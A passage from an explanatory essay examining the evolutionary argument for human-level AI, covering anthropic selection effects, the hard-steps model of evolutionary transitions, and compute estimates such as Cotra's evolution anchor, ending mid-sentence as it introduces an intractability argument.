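People argued from natural selection to intelligent machines long before computer searches had produced results like these. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), the mathematician Alan Turing suggested building a simple "child machine" and educating it. He compared the machine's structure to hereditary material, changes to it to mutations, and the experimenter's judgement to natural selection. He hoped this would be faster than evolution, because survival of the fittest is a slow way to measure advantages, and an experimenter who finds the cause of a weakness can probably think of a change to correct it.

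In 1976 the roboticist Hans Moravec compared building intelligent machines to achieving flight. Birds, bats and insects showed that heavier-than-air flight was possible before people mastered it, and he thought that intelligent animals should give engineers "great confidence" that they would soon succeed too. But in *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future* (1976), he also wrote that after thirty years of effort, human performance seemed as elusive as ever in most areas. He thought computers needed about a million times more processing power. In *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976), a critic with the initials JMC, probably the AI pioneer John McCarthy, replied that even a billion times more might not be enough with the ideas of the time.

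Birds prove that flight is possible, but not that people can achieve it soon. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI* uses data on engines to suggest that one could have forecast powered flight from the date when engines matched the power-to-weight ratio of bird muscle. This counts against the objection that engineers might have needed a long series of crashed prototypes because evolution took billions of generations to produce birds. But flight is a single case, and intelligence may be a different kind of problem.

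In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers reduced the evolutionary argument to two premises. The first is that evolution produced human intelligence by mechanical, non-miraculous means. The second is that if evolution can do that, we can probably produce human-level AI before long. Few scientists would dispute the first premise. The second is much less secure, because it bases a claim about what engineers can do soon on something that happened once, over billions of years.

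### Two versions of the argument

Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, break the argument into smaller steps in two ways. They call one version the argument from problem difficulty:

1. Evolution produced human intelligence.
2. If evolution produced human intelligence, then doing so is not extremely hard for evolutionary processes.
3. If it is not extremely hard for evolutionary processes, then building human-level machine intelligence is not extremely difficult for engineers.
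4. If it is not extremely difficult for engineers, they will probably do it before long.

The other version, the argument from evolutionary algorithms, keeps the first two premises but replaces the rest with the claim that computers will soon be fast enough to repeat, within a human timescale, all the selection that produced human intelligence. Engineers could then evolve intelligence without understanding it. Shulman and Bostrom doubted the claim about computers because they estimated that even another century of growth in computing power would not be enough for a straightforward simulation.

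The argument from problem difficulty avoids that estimate, but its third premise needs evidence about engineers, which evolution cannot supply. Shulman and Bostrom point out that someone with enough faith in engineers would not need the evolutionary argument, because sufficiently clever people might solve problems that blind search could not. Engineers may have an advantage because they can select for intelligence directly, even where natural selection would not favour it. They can also set gradually harder tests and abandon a design that has reached a dead end.

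Both versions rest on the second premise. Shulman and Bostrom describe two possibilities. In "Non-hard Intelligence", a smooth path of small improvements leads from the simplest nervous systems to human brains, and most planets with life eventually produce human-level intelligence. In "Hard Intelligence", no such path exists, and only one planet with life in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ produces it, by luck. If intelligence is hard in this sense, a perfect simulation of Earth's history, run with different random mutations, would almost certainly fail to produce human-level intelligence.

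### Why our own existence proves so little

The fact that evolution produced us doesn't show that intelligence is easy to evolve, because anyone who considers the question must live on a planet where intelligent life evolved. In a large enough universe, a few planets will have intelligent inhabitants even if intelligence is extremely hard to evolve, and those inhabitants will all find that evolution succeeded on their planet, just as we do. This is an observation selection effect, a bias that arises because observers can only find themselves where observers came to exist.

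Philosophers disagree about how to correct for the effect. Shulman and Bostrom illustrate the disagreement with a case they call God's Coin Toss. God tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, he creates ten people, in rooms numbered 1 to 10. If it lands tails, he creates 1,000 people, in rooms numbered 1 to 1,000. You know all this and discover that you are in one of the first ten rooms. How likely is it that the coin landed heads?

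Under the Self-Sampling Assumption, you should reason as if you were a random member of a group of observers called the reference class. Suppose this class includes everyone God created. Before you learn your room number, heads and tails are equally likely. You were certain to be in one of the first ten rooms if the coin landed heads, but had only a 1 in 100 chance if it landed tails. Learning that you are in one of those rooms therefore makes the odds 100 to 1 in favour of heads.

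The Self-Indication Assumption adds that your existence is evidence for hypotheses on which more observers exist. Tails creates 100 times as many people, so before you learn your room number the odds are 100 to 1 in favour of tails. The room number then favours heads by the same factor, which brings the odds back to even.

| | Chance of heads before you learn your room | Chance of heads afterwards |
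|---|---|---|
| Self-Sampling Assumption | 50% | 99% |
| Self-Indication Assumption | 1% | 50% |

In the case of evolution, planets take the place of the rooms. If the reference class is all evolved intelligent beings, every member finds that evolution produced intelligence on its planet, whether such planets are common or rare. Under the Self-Sampling Assumption, our existence therefore gives the second premise no support.

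Under the Self-Indication Assumption, the evolution of human minds is overwhelming evidence that intelligence is not hard to evolve, because there would be about 10¹⁰⁰⁰ times as many planets with observers like us if it were not hard. Shulman and Bostrom calculate that even if other evidence made Hard Intelligence a trillion trillion times more probable than the alternative, someone who accepts the assumption should still bet ten billion dollars against a cent that intelligence is not hard.

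Even then, the assumption does not favour the easiest possible evolution of intelligence, because it counts only observers in our situation. We appeared about 4.5 billion years after our planet formed and see no sign of aliens. If intelligence evolved quickly everywhere, older civilisations might have settled the Earth before we could evolve. The assumption therefore favours hypotheses in which intelligence evolves fairly reliably but slowly, or in which some obstacle stops civilisations from spreading between the stars.

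Both assumptions have awkward consequences. Under the Self-Indication Assumption, anyone who gives any chance to the universe containing infinitely many observers like us must become certain that it does. The assumption would also let someone settle how hard brains are to evolve without looking at any fossils. The Self-Sampling Assumption gives different answers for different reference classes. In the coin toss, if the class includes only people who have learned that they are in the first ten rooms, the chance of heads stays at 50%. The Self-Sampling Assumption also leads to the Doomsday Argument, in which a person's place in the order of human births is treated like a room number and implies that humanity will probably end sooner than we would otherwise expect. Several philosophers adopted the Self-Indication Assumption to avoid this conclusion.

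Since neither assumption is established, the evolutionary argument would be much more secure if it had evidence that counts under both.

### Evidence from other animals

The selection effect hides only the difficulty of evolving things that observers need in order to exist. Shulman and Bostrom give the example of echolocation, which humans did not need. Suppose we thought that animals that echolocate were equally likely to exist on 1% of planets like ours or on all of them. Finding such animals on Earth would then make "all" 100 times as likely as "1%", even under the Self-Sampling Assumption.

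We can use intelligent animals outside the human line of descent in the same way. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses lived at least 560 million years ago and was a tiny wormlike creature with a primitive nervous system. Octopuses evolved large nervous systems, good memories and the ability to use tools. The line that led to crows separated from ours about 300 million years ago. A captive crow named Betty, without training, bent a straight wire into a hook to lift a bucket of food out of a tube. Elephants, whose line separated from ours about 100 million years ago, use tools and can recognise themselves in mirrors.

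These animals did not all inherit the same brain. A report quoted by the economist Brad DeLong describes research in which the mature circuits for complex thought in birds and mammals looked remarkably alike, although they developed at different times and in different brain regions. Octopus brains look very different from both. Human evolution did not require crows or octopuses to become clever, so their cleverness is good evidence that evolving tool use and flexible learning from a worm's nervous system is not extremely hard.

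The evidence is weaker for the rest of the path. Shulman's slides list three possibilities. Human-level intelligence may evolve fairly easily from such animals, it may require another improbable step, or the wormlike ancestor may, by luck, have had a brain design that was unusually easy to extend, which benefited every descendant. Eyes show how this could happen, since they evolved separately in many lineages but all use opsins, light-sensitive proteins that their common ancestor already had.

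A clever animal's brain may also be a poor starting point for evolving greater intelligence. Shulman and Bostrom compare this to chess programs, which beat people at chess with methods that do not extend to other tasks. If crow intelligence cannot develop much further, then even if it evolved easily, that is weak evidence about how easily human intelligence could evolve.

The lack of other human-level species is weaker evidence that the last step is hard than it seems, because the first species to reach that level may take over the niche and prevent others from following. *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (Mills, Macalady and colleagues, 2025) suggests that human-like intelligence may have evolved more than once among our close relatives before our own species drove the others to extinction. Researchers still debate whether we caused the extinction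 of the Neanderthals.

### Five locks and one hour

The timing of evolution provides another kind of evidence. In 1983 the physicist Brandon Carter noticed that intelligence took about as long to appear on Earth as the Earth will remain habitable, to within a factor of about two. The match is odd because one period depends on biology and the other on the Sun. If intelligence typically evolved much faster than that, we should expect to find ourselves on a much younger Earth. If it typically took about as long, the match would be a coincidence. Carter preferred to think that intelligence typically takes far longer to evolve than a planet stays habitable. In that case, most planets never produce it, and the few that do usually produce it late in their habitable period.

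Carter attributed the long expected wait to a small number of hard steps. In *Five or six step scenario for evolution?* (2007), he defines a hard step as one that is essential for intelligent observers but "against the odds within the allowed time". The origin of life is a common candidate.

The economist Robin Hanson explained the consequences with a story about locks, which Shulman and Bostrom quote. Someone has an hour to open five combination locks by trial and error, without remembering which combinations have failed. On average, the easiest lock takes 0.01 hours and the others take 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 hours. Nearly everyone fails, and we hear only about the successes. In Hanson's example of a success, the two easiest locks together take about five minutes, and the other three take roughly 15, 17 and 19 minutes. Nobody could tell from these times which lock normally takes 100 hours.

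The times are similar because the chance of opening a very hard lock is almost the same in every minute of the hour. Suppose there are only two locks, which take 10 hours and 1,000 hours to open on average, and a person must open one before trying the other. The chance of opening both within the hour is about 1 in 20,000. In the successful attempts, each lock takes about 20 minutes on average, leaving about 20 minutes at the end. Replacing the 1,000-hour lock with one that takes a million years would make success far rarer but would hardly change these times.

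More generally, *n* hard steps divide the available time *T* into *n* + 1 periods of equal average length, including the time left over:

average time left = *T* / (*n* + 1)

Carter originally assumed that the Earth would stay habitable for about 10 billion years. Roughly half of that remains, which suggests one hard step. Later climate models put the total closer to 5.6 billion years, with a little over 1 billion left, which suggests about four hard steps. The estimate is imprecise because the periods vary a lot from one successful planet to another. *The hard steps model and whole Earth-system transitions* (Watson, 2025) gives a range of three to six steps.

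The time left over is stronger evidence against a large number of hard steps than against a small number. If *n* hard steps have all occurred, the chance that the last one came within the first 80% of the available time is 0.8ⁿ. This is 21% for seven steps and about 1 in 5 billion for 100. If the model is right, we can therefore largely rule out that human intelligence needed hundreds of hard steps.

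The model also suggests that these steps are rarely close together. Our ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees about 6 million years ago. If there were five hard steps and the last was the appearance of humans, the chance that any of the other four fell within those 6 million years is about 0.5%.

Luck could still have played a large part. The number of hard steps is small, but the timing cannot show how hard each one was, and one sufficiently improbable step would make the second premise false. Shulman and Bostrom also describe a scenario in which nervous systems evolve quickly on most planets, but nearly always in a form that cannot be extended to human level, and the first form to appear crowds out the rest. Human-level intelligence would then be rare, but the history of the planets where it evolved would look the same as if it were common.

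### Luck or a slow planet?

Snyder-Beattie, Sandberg and colleagues (2021), in *The Timing of Evolutionary Transitions Suggests Intelligent Life is Rare*, turned Carter's argument into a statistical estimate. They used the dates of four transitions (the origins of life, complex cells, sexual reproduction and intelligence) to infer how long each would normally take. Before taking the dates into account, they allowed each average wait to be anything from a few minutes to 10¹⁰ billion years, with every order of magnitude equally likely. They corrected for the selection effect by dividing the probability of the observed dates by the probability that all four transitions would happen in time.

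Average waits much shorter than the observed ones fit the dates badly. Much longer waits fit them reasonably well, however long they are, just as the million-year lock is hard to distinguish from the 1,000-hour one. With all four transitions included, the analysis assigned only 0.03% of the final probability to cases where a planet like Earth has more than a 1% chance of producing intelligence in time. It assigned about 89% to cases where the chance is below 1 in 10²⁴, a number roughly equal to the count of stars in the observable universe.

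Much of this result comes from the starting assumptions. Under them, the probability that a planet like Earth has more than a 1% chance of producing intelligence was already only 18%. The dates lowered that to 0.03%, but they cannot be used to tell whether a transition normally takes 100 billion years or a billion billion. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues admit that how seriously to take extremely long waits depends only on the starting assumptions. They reply that optimism would require very strict ones. Even a 10% probability that intelligence has more than a 10% chance would require assuming from the start that none of the four transitions takes more than about 16 billion years on average.

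Mills and colleagues question whether there were any hard steps. They focus on five common candidates: the origins of life, oxygen-producing photosynthesis, complex cells, animals and *Homo sapiens*. The main reason for thinking these events improbable is that each seems to have happened only once, but an event can look unique without being improbable.

An evolutionary event may seem to have happened only once because the evidence of other occurrences has disappeared. More than a billion years ago, the ancestor of plants and many algae acquired its photosynthetic organs by absorbing a bacterium. Biologists long thought this had happened only once, until they found that an amoeba called *Paulinella* had done much the same thing separately, around 100 million years ago. Only three photosynthetic species of *Paulinella* are known. If they had lived and died out a billion years ago, we would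 probably never have learned of them.

The first life may also have prevented life from arising again. It could have eaten or outcompeted any new life that began to form. Later, photosynthesis added oxygen to the air, which destroyed the chemical conditions in which life had first arisen.

Mills and colleagues argue that human intelligence appeared late because Earth took a long time to develop the conditions for it. Complex cells and animals both need oxygen, which was almost absent from the air for roughly the first half of Earth's history. People need at least 53% of the present level to live somewhere permanently, and the atmosphere has reliably held that much only for about the last 400 million years. On their account, Carter was wrong to assume that nothing could have delayed the appearance of intelligence.

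The two groups disagree about why the transitions took so long. In the main model of Snyder-Beattie and colleagues, each transition has a constant chance of happening once the previous one is complete, so a long delay suggests a low chance. Mills and colleagues think the chance may have been zero until the environment changed, and perhaps high afterwards.

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues anticipated this objection. They ran a version of their model in which land vertebrates and then intelligence became possible only after oxygen had risen. Fast transitions became more probable, but there was still an over 60% probability that the chance of intelligence is below 1 in 10¹². This result again depends on their starting assumption that the waits could be enormous. They also argue that chance is the simplest explanation, because an environmental explanation has to account for the delay before every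 transition.

Mills and colleagues offer oxygen as a partial explanation, since its level may have risen predictably once photosynthesis existed. They do not claim to have disproved the hard-steps model, and they acknowledge that their five candidate steps are spread fairly evenly through Earth's history, as the model predicts. This even spacing is weaker evidence for the model than it seems, because researchers often choose candidates partly for being well spaced.

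Watson combines the two views. He adds a delay after a hard step, when the next one cannot happen because the planet is still changing. If these delays total 1.5 billion years, the best estimate falls from four hard steps to between two and three. He suggests photosynthesis, complex cells and the combination of traits that distinguishes humans from other animals as the hard steps. He includes the last because he sees no fundamental reason why a technological species could not have evolved at any time in the past 500 million years.

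Astronomers may be able to test these ideas by studying the atmospheres of distant planets. If Watson is right that photosynthesis was a hard step, atmospheres made oxygen-rich by life should be so rare that we will almost certainly find none. If Mills and colleagues are right, such atmospheres should be common on planets like Earth. Finding a second, independent origin of any of the proposed hard steps would also show that it was not extremely improbable.

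### What engineers would have to repeat

Much of this dispute has little bearing on the prospects of AI. The origins of life, photosynthesis and complex cells may all have needed extraordinary luck, but engineers start with electricity and working computers, so they do not have to repeat any of those steps. Machine intelligence could therefore be fairly easy to build even if the universe contains almost no intelligent life. The relevant question is how hard it was for human minds to evolve from simple nervous systems, and the evidence from octopuses and crows is encouraging for the first part of that path.

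The remaining doubt is mostly about the step from clever animals to humans, and language is an obvious candidate for what made that step possible. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues describe the possibility that people can build sentences inside sentences only because several genetic variants, each useless alone, happened to spread and combine. Others think language evolved gradually under selection, as the eye did, and nobody knows which account is right.

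Engineers have partly bypassed this question too. Gradient descent has produced models that use language fluently, and no selection effect exaggerates that evidence, because we would still be here if the training had failed. Their success shows that engineers who already have language can give it to a machine without repeating evolution's luck. It doesn't show that language is easy to invent, because the models learned from text that people wrote.

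The evolutionary argument establishes that a physical system can be intelligent and that a process without foresight can produce one. A single example is enough to show this, however improbable it was. The argument does not establish that a computer can be such a system, and some philosophers deny that it can. The argument also supports the claim that engineers can succeed, but only if the path from simple brains to human ones did not depend on extreme luck and engineers can search at least as effectively as evolution did. Even then, it does not show how long success will take. For example, engineers have been trying to build a fusion power station since the 1950s, although the Sun proves that nuclear fusion can supply energy for billions of years.

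## Do evolution's billions of years show that a training run is too short?

Life is more than 3.5 billion years old, and human-level intelligence appeared only at the very end of that time. Natural selection acted on enormous populations across a whole planet, and it was good at exploiting any improvement within reach. The strongest version of the time argument is that if evolution still took that long, a search lasting a few months in a data centre seems to have no chance. The argument also depends on the premise that gradient descent is not efficient enough to make up the difference.

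In *Elephants Don't Play Chess*, the roboticist Rodney Brooks (1990) drew a narrower conclusion from the same timetable. By his dates, single cells appeared about 3.5 billion years ago, fish 550 million years ago, humans in roughly their present form 2.5 million years ago, and writing less than 5,000 years ago. He reasoned that evolution had spent most of its time on sensing the surroundings, moving around and staying alive, so these must be the hard part, and language, reasoning and expert knowledge are "all rather simple" once an animal can do them.

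The dates support this less than they seem to. By Brooks's own figures, about 3 of the 3.5 billion years had passed before the first fish appeared, and for most of that time nothing alive had a nervous system. He also counted survival and reproduction as part of the hard problem, which engineers don't have to solve. A long wait is also poor evidence that a step was hard. Low oxygen may have caused the delay, or the steps may have taken similar lengths of time however hard each was, as in Hanson's example of the five locks.

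If Brooks was right about reasoning, it would need little further search once the basic abilities were in place, so his argument counts against the claim that a training run is too short. He insisted that those abilities had to come first, but language models that write software and solve mathematical problems without ever having controlled a body are strong evidence that they don't have to.

### Four ways to measure a search

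A search can be short in years but long by another measure. The table compares a large training run with evolution since the first nervous systems, which appeared about 600 million years ago according to Cotra's *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020).

| Measure | Evolution since the first neurons | Large training run |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 600 million years | about 4 months |
| Rounds | 600 million generations, at one a year | 450,000 steps |
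| Computation | about 10⁴¹ FLOP | about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP |
| Storage for the result | 750 megabytes | 758 gigabytes |

The figures for steps and storage are from K2-Horizon's largest model, and the figure for computation is from a larger run, xAI's Grok 4. The four months follow from a trend in Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits*, in which frontier runs get 1.4 times longer each year and reach a full year around 2029. One generation a year is a round number, since some worms breed within days and apes take more than a decade.

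Years are the least useful measure for this comparison, because a computer can run through in seconds what takes an animal a lifetime. Evolution went through only about 1,300 times as many generations as a training run has steps, but a generation is not equivalent to a training step.

The training run is the longer search if length is measured by information. At MacKay's rate of one bit per generation, an asexual population would gather 600 million bits, or 75 megabytes, in 600 million generations. A sexual population could gather more, but its genome could still hold only 750 megabytes. K2-Horizon's 15.1 trillion tokens carry at most 18 bits each, or 34 terabytes in total. This comparison shows that the time argument depends heavily on the choice of unit, but it doesn't prove that the run was long enough, because much of the text is repetitive and a bit gained from a worm's survival isn't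 equivalent to a bit of prose.

Computation is the best unit for this argument because it accounts for how fast computers are, and we can at least try to estimate it for both evolution and training.

### Counting the operations

Cotra's estimate was part of a forecast of transformative AI, which she defined as AI with at least as much impact on the world as the Industrial Revolution. She asked how much computation all the nervous systems in evolutionary history had performed. Nematodes, a group of tiny worms, number somewhere between 10²⁰ and 10²² today. She took 10²¹ as the typical number of animals alive at any time over the period, and assumed that the average animal did as much computation as a nematode, about 10,000 FLOP per second. Together they would perform 10²⁵ FLOP per second. Although 7 billion human brains at 10¹⁵ FLOP per second each add 7 × 10²⁴, people hardly affect the total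 over evolutionary history because there have been billions of us only recently.

Six hundred million years is roughly 10¹⁶ seconds, so the evolution anchor is

10¹⁶ seconds × 10²⁵ FLOP per second = 10⁴¹ FLOP

According to Epoch AI, the largest known training run is Grok 4's, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. That is too small by a factor of 2 × 10¹⁴, and equals about 50 seconds of evolution. Developers rarely publish these totals, so newer models may have used more, but a run ten times larger would still be too small by a factor of 2 × 10¹³.

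Training computation for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, it would reach 10⁴¹ FLOP in about 20 years, but the rate is unlikely to last that long. Epoch AI estimates that longer runs have provided about a third of the growth since 2018, and thinks runs of more than a year are unlikely under current conditions.

The lifetime anchor gives a very different answer. If a brain performs 10¹⁵ FLOP per second and takes 10⁹ seconds, or about 32 years, to reach its peak, it has performed 10²⁴ FLOP by then. Grok 4's training run used 500 times as much. That run is therefore 200 trillion times too short if training corresponds to evolution, or 500 times longer than it needs to be if training corresponds to growing up.

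Cotra raised her middle estimate for this anchor from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP for three reasons. Babies may inherit useful expectations about faces, objects and language, which a network has to learn. Human technology also tends to take far more resources to make than its natural counterpart. And models were already learning from much more experience than people do; she put GPT-3's training text at about 100 lifetimes of reading. She then raised the estimate to 10²⁸ because companies would already have built transformative AI if it were much cheaper. Grok 4's training compute was half of the first raised estimate and a twentieth of the second.

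Shulman and Bostrom made their own estimate of evolution's computation by counting neurons. They assumed 10¹⁹ insects with 100,000 neurons each, then multiplied by ten to include all other animals, for a total of 10²⁵ neurons. They calculated that a computer would need a speed of 10³¹ to 10⁴⁴ FLOP per second to simulate a billion years of this activity in one year. Over that year, which is about 3 × 10⁷ seconds, it would perform a total of 3 × 10³⁸ to 3 × 10⁵¹ FLOP.

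The bottom of that range seems to be a mistake. Their simple model of a neuron needs 1,000 FLOP per second, and they allow that modeling many neurons together could reduce this by two or three orders of magnitude. That leaves at least 1 FLOP per second for each neuron, or 10²⁵ for all of them. Simulating a billion years in one year multiplies this by 10⁹, so the lowest speed should be 10³⁴ FLOP per second, not 10³¹. The lowest total for the year is then 3 × 10⁴¹ FLOP, which is close to Cotra's figure. This agreement is only limited reassurance, because a more detailed model of each neuron would raise the total by up to ten orders of magnitude.

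Ahuja and Schmidt's *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report* takes a third approach, converting the energy that the Earth has received from the Sun into computation at the efficiency of the human body or brain. The draft gives upper limits of 2 × 10⁴⁰ and 6 × 10⁴⁰ FLOP, slightly below Cotra's estimate. These limits must depend on further assumptions about how much of the energy counts, because all the sunlight that reached the Earth in 600 million years, converted at the rate of a 20-watt brain performing 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, would give about 10⁴⁷ FLOP.

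### Corrections in both directions

Even if 10⁴¹ is the right total, most of those operations did little to produce intelligence. Selection often favoured other uses of an animal's energy, and Shulman and Bostrom add that in a very dangerous environment, an animal may die before it benefits from a better ability to learn. Much of selection's effect was on other traits, such as defences against evolving parasites. The same lethal mutations also kept arising, because evolution cannot stop producing kinds of change that have failed before.

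Cotra points out that evolution's populations were probably far larger than an efficient search would need, since food and space determined their size. Many animals also lived or died by luck, so survival was a noisy measure of ability. An engineer could test fewer candidates, measure their ability with less noise, and end each test without simulating a whole life. Gradient descent reduces the computation further, because each step uses information about how changing each parameter would affect the error, instead of one result per animal.

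Shulman and Bostrom thought that avoiding evolution's inefficiencies might reduce the compute needed by 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude, and saw no good way to narrow this down. A reduction of 5 orders of magnitude would bring Cotra's figure down to 10³⁶ FLOP, or 2 billion times Grok 4's run. A reduction of 10 would leave 20,000 times Grok 4's run. A reduction of 25 would leave 10¹⁶ FLOP, which a single modern AI chip can perform in under a minute. This last figure is hardly credible, but nothing in the biological estimate rules it out.

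Other corrections make the total larger. Nuño Sempere's *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report* argues that neurons respond to an environment, so rerunning evolution would also require simulating the environment. He estimates that the video game Minecraft needs about 5 × 10¹¹ FLOP per second, while a detailed planet could exceed the capacity of any supercomputer. One Minecraft world would add almost nothing to the 10²⁵ FLOP per second for neurons. A separate Minecraft world for each of the 10²¹ worms would need 5 × 10³² FLOP per second, raising the total from 10⁴¹ to about 5 × 10⁴⁸ FLOP.

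Shulman and Bostrom doubt that a good environment for evolving intelligence has to resemble nature closely. Simple worlds designed to reward reasoning might work better, and they would take much less computation to run. AI developers already train models on tasks of this kind, where the environment is a programming problem and a set of tests. But nobody has shown how simple a world can be and still produce general intelligence from scratch, so Sempere's objection leaves the total very uncertain.

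Cotra also left out whatever came before true neurons, and for the simplest animals, simulating the DNA might take more computation than simulating the nervous system. Finally, we may live on one of the few planets where evolution produced human-level intelligence. If only one in a million planets with simple nervous systems gets that far, the expected computation per success is a million times higher, or 10⁴⁷ FLOP.

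### Starting from human text

A language model starts further along than evolution did, because its training text records what people have worked out over thousands of years, using brains that evolution had already built. Brooks considered an early version of this reply, that AI researchers could skip evolution's slow stages by starting with symbols. He rejected it because the symbol-based robots of his day performed worse than robots built up from sensing and acting. One could defend him today by arguing that human text already reflects its authors' experience of the physical world.

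The cultural part of this inheritance also took computation to produce. About 100 billion people have ever lived. If each had performed a full 10²⁴ FLOP while growing up, the total would be 10³⁵, which is a millionth of the evolution anchor but 200 million times more than Grok 4's training run. This estimate is too high because many of those people died young and very few left any writing.

Whether training on human text makes up for a short run depends on the claim. If the claim is that a training run can produce an intelligent system, the run doesn't have to start from nothing. Children don't either, since they are born with an evolved brain and learn arithmetic from teachers. The argument from evolution's billions of years then fails, because the run doesn't have to repeat work that was finished long ago.

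If the claim is instead that blind search can produce intelligence quickly by itself, training on text weakens it considerably. Intelligent beings wrote the text, so the total time has to include at least part of the time it took to produce them.

A training run does not have to repeat all of evolution's work, because text provides an enormous number of examples of what thinking produces, with a correct answer for every token. Natural selection provides much less specific feedback, such as whether an animal was eaten. Text contains very little of the genome's instructions for building a brain, and no list of a brain's connections, so gradient descent still has to find its own internal mechanisms, such as the one that Claude uses to count characters. Finding a mechanism that reproduces good reasoning is probably much easier than evolving reasoning in a world where nobody reasons yet, but we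 don't know how much easier.

### Learning without human examples

We can test how much training depends on human examples by removing them. AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, first learned from human games. In 2017 DeepMind trained a successor, AlphaGo Zero, entirely through games against itself. After three days of training, it won 100 games to 0 against the version that had beaten Lee.

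AlphaZero, which followed later that year, used the same approach for chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi. It knew the rules and began by playing at random. In chess it overtook Stockfish, one of the strongest programs of the time, after about four hours. DeepMind generated the games on 5,000 specialised chips. Even at top speed, these would perform fewer than 10²² operations in four hours. By Cotra's estimate, evolution performed as many in a thousandth of a second. A later system, MuZero, played at a similar level without a built-in model of the rules to plan with.

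These results show that a search without human examples can go from random behaviour to superhuman skill in hours. But board games are an unusually favourable case, because a computer can simulate them perfectly and very fast, and every game ends with a clear result. Evolution also never selected animals for playing chess, so its 600 million years are no guide to how long learning chess should take.

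Cotra makes a fairer comparison with abilities that evolution did select for, such as recognising objects and controlling movement. Machine learning had already made substantial progress on these with vastly less computation. Her main example is AlphaStar, a DeepMind system that plays the strategy game StarCraft II. Its training used about 10²³ FLOP, less than a second's worth of evolution. If such abilities required as much computation as evolution used in total, AlphaStar should have been no more capable than the first tiny, jellyfish-like animals with neurons. But AlphaStar learned from human games before it played against itself, and people usually label the pictures that train image classifiers, so neither tests what search can do without human help.

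AdA, a DeepMind agent from 2023, comes closer. It learned by trial and error, without human demonstrations, in a simulated three-dimensional world with a vast range of automatically generated tasks. It could then work out unfamiliar tasks in that world in a few attempts, about as quickly as people. This is evidence that search can produce a fast learner without copying one. However, people designed the world and the system that generated the tasks, and what AdA learned there does not extend to language or mathematics.

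For those subjects, even methods that seem to avoid human data usually depend on it. In Absolute Zero, a 2025 method, a language model invents programming problems for itself and checks its answers by running code. This stage uses no human-written problems, but it starts with a model already pre-trained on human text.

AlphaZero is a counterexample to the claim that blind search needs an evolutionary timescale to produce impressive abilities. But no system has yet acquired anything like the breadth of a current language model without learning from people, so we don't know how much computation it would take to reach general intelligence from scratch.

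### Can biology supply the number?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher, rejects this way of estimating. His *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021) includes an imaginary conversation with Moravec, who in 1988 estimated that the human brain performs 10¹³ operations per second. Moravec forecast that supercomputers would reach this speed by about 2010, and that human-level AI would arrive with them. Supercomputers reached it in 2008, but human-level AI did not follow.

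Yudkowsky's explanation is that when AI arrives depends on three things: how much computing power is available, how much people know about building minds, and how much computing power they need given that knowledge. Moravec had a good graph of the first and almost no information about the other two. The same objection applies to the argument from evolution's billions of years. Evolution shows how much search it took to find intelligence with no knowledge at all, but not how quickly that amount falls as knowledge grows.

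Yudkowsky is also confident that a mind could run on less computation than a human brain uses. A typical neuron can fire at most about 200 times a second, so the brain has to do many things in parallel that a fast chip could do in sequence with less computation. He adds that the brain uses about half a million times the minimum energy that physics requires for its computation. This point is weaker, because the brain could waste energy on each operation without performing unnecessary operations.

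The record of Cotra's forecast since 2020 partly supports him. She gave transformative AI a 50% chance of arriving by 2052, according to *Biological Anchors*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten. A later essay on the same blog, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), concludes that this now looks about twenty years too late. Her forecasts of spending and of the price of computation were close. Her main error was to assume that better algorithms would make training about 30% more efficient each year, when later data suggested about 200%. Over ten years, the slower rate cuts the computation needed for a given result by a factor of 14, and the faster one by a factor of 59,000.

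So the largest error was in estimating how fast knowledge would reduce the computation needed, a rate Yudkowsky had called hard to quantify. But he also expected a fundamentally new approach to overtake the existing one, and the essay argues that none has and that progress has mostly followed measurable trends. With the faster rates, an updated version of Cotra's model forecasts AGI in 2030, though this forecast could also turn out to be wrong.

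We can learn little about the evolution anchor from the forecast's errors, because it had only a small part in the forecast. Epoch AI's summary gives it a weight of 10% and the lifetime anchor 5%. Most of the rest went to estimates in between, which combined the brain's speed with the amount of data networks seemed to need. The 2026 essay finds that keeping only the most plausible of these estimates barely changes the result. The essay also gives the evolution anchor as 10⁴⁵ FLOP, but Cotra's figure is 10⁴¹.

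### An upper limit without a lower one

Cotra used evolution's total computation mainly as a generous estimate of how much would be enough. She thought there was about a 90% chance that 10⁴¹ FLOP or less could train a transformative model with 2020 methods, if developers also had suitable data and environments. She considered 75% defensible too, but could not see how anyone would justify 50% or less. The figure is an upper limit only in this loose sense, because repeating evolution could take much more computation if the environment were demanding to simulate or if evolution on Earth was very lucky.

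Evolution's billions of years would show that a training run is too short only if intelligence could not be produced with less computation than evolution used. One slow success cannot establish that. A person can find a house by knocking on every door in the city, but a visitor with the address may need only a few minutes. To establish a lower limit, someone would have to prove that no feasible method can do better. Valiant and Kaznatcheev proved results of this kind for certain evolutionary problems, but nobody has done so for intelligence.

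Evidence from training runs could still make the time argument more plausible. At the recent growth rate, the largest runs would pass 10²⁸ FLOP in about two years and 10³¹ in about six. If models trained at that scale still could not retain what they learned from experience, or made no progress outside the subjects that human text covers well, that would be a reason to think that search needs far more computation than developers can afford. It would be better evidence than the age of life on Earth because it would concern the kind of search that developers use.

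## Is there a reason in principle why search could not produce intelligence?

In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) claim to prove that no feasible method can find intelligence by learning from human examples. They accept, for the sake of argument, that thinking is a form of computation, so a program that behaves like a person may well exist. But they argue that finding it is intractable, because the time and data needed grow faster than any polynomial as situations become more complex.

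### An engineer with perfect data

Their proof concerns an imaginary engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who collects examples of human behaviour. Each example pairs a situation *s* with something a person might do in it. The examples contain no errors, and Dr. Ingenia can use any learning method, including ones that nobody has invented yet. The task is to find a program *A*, no longer than a limit *K*, that meets a very low standard:

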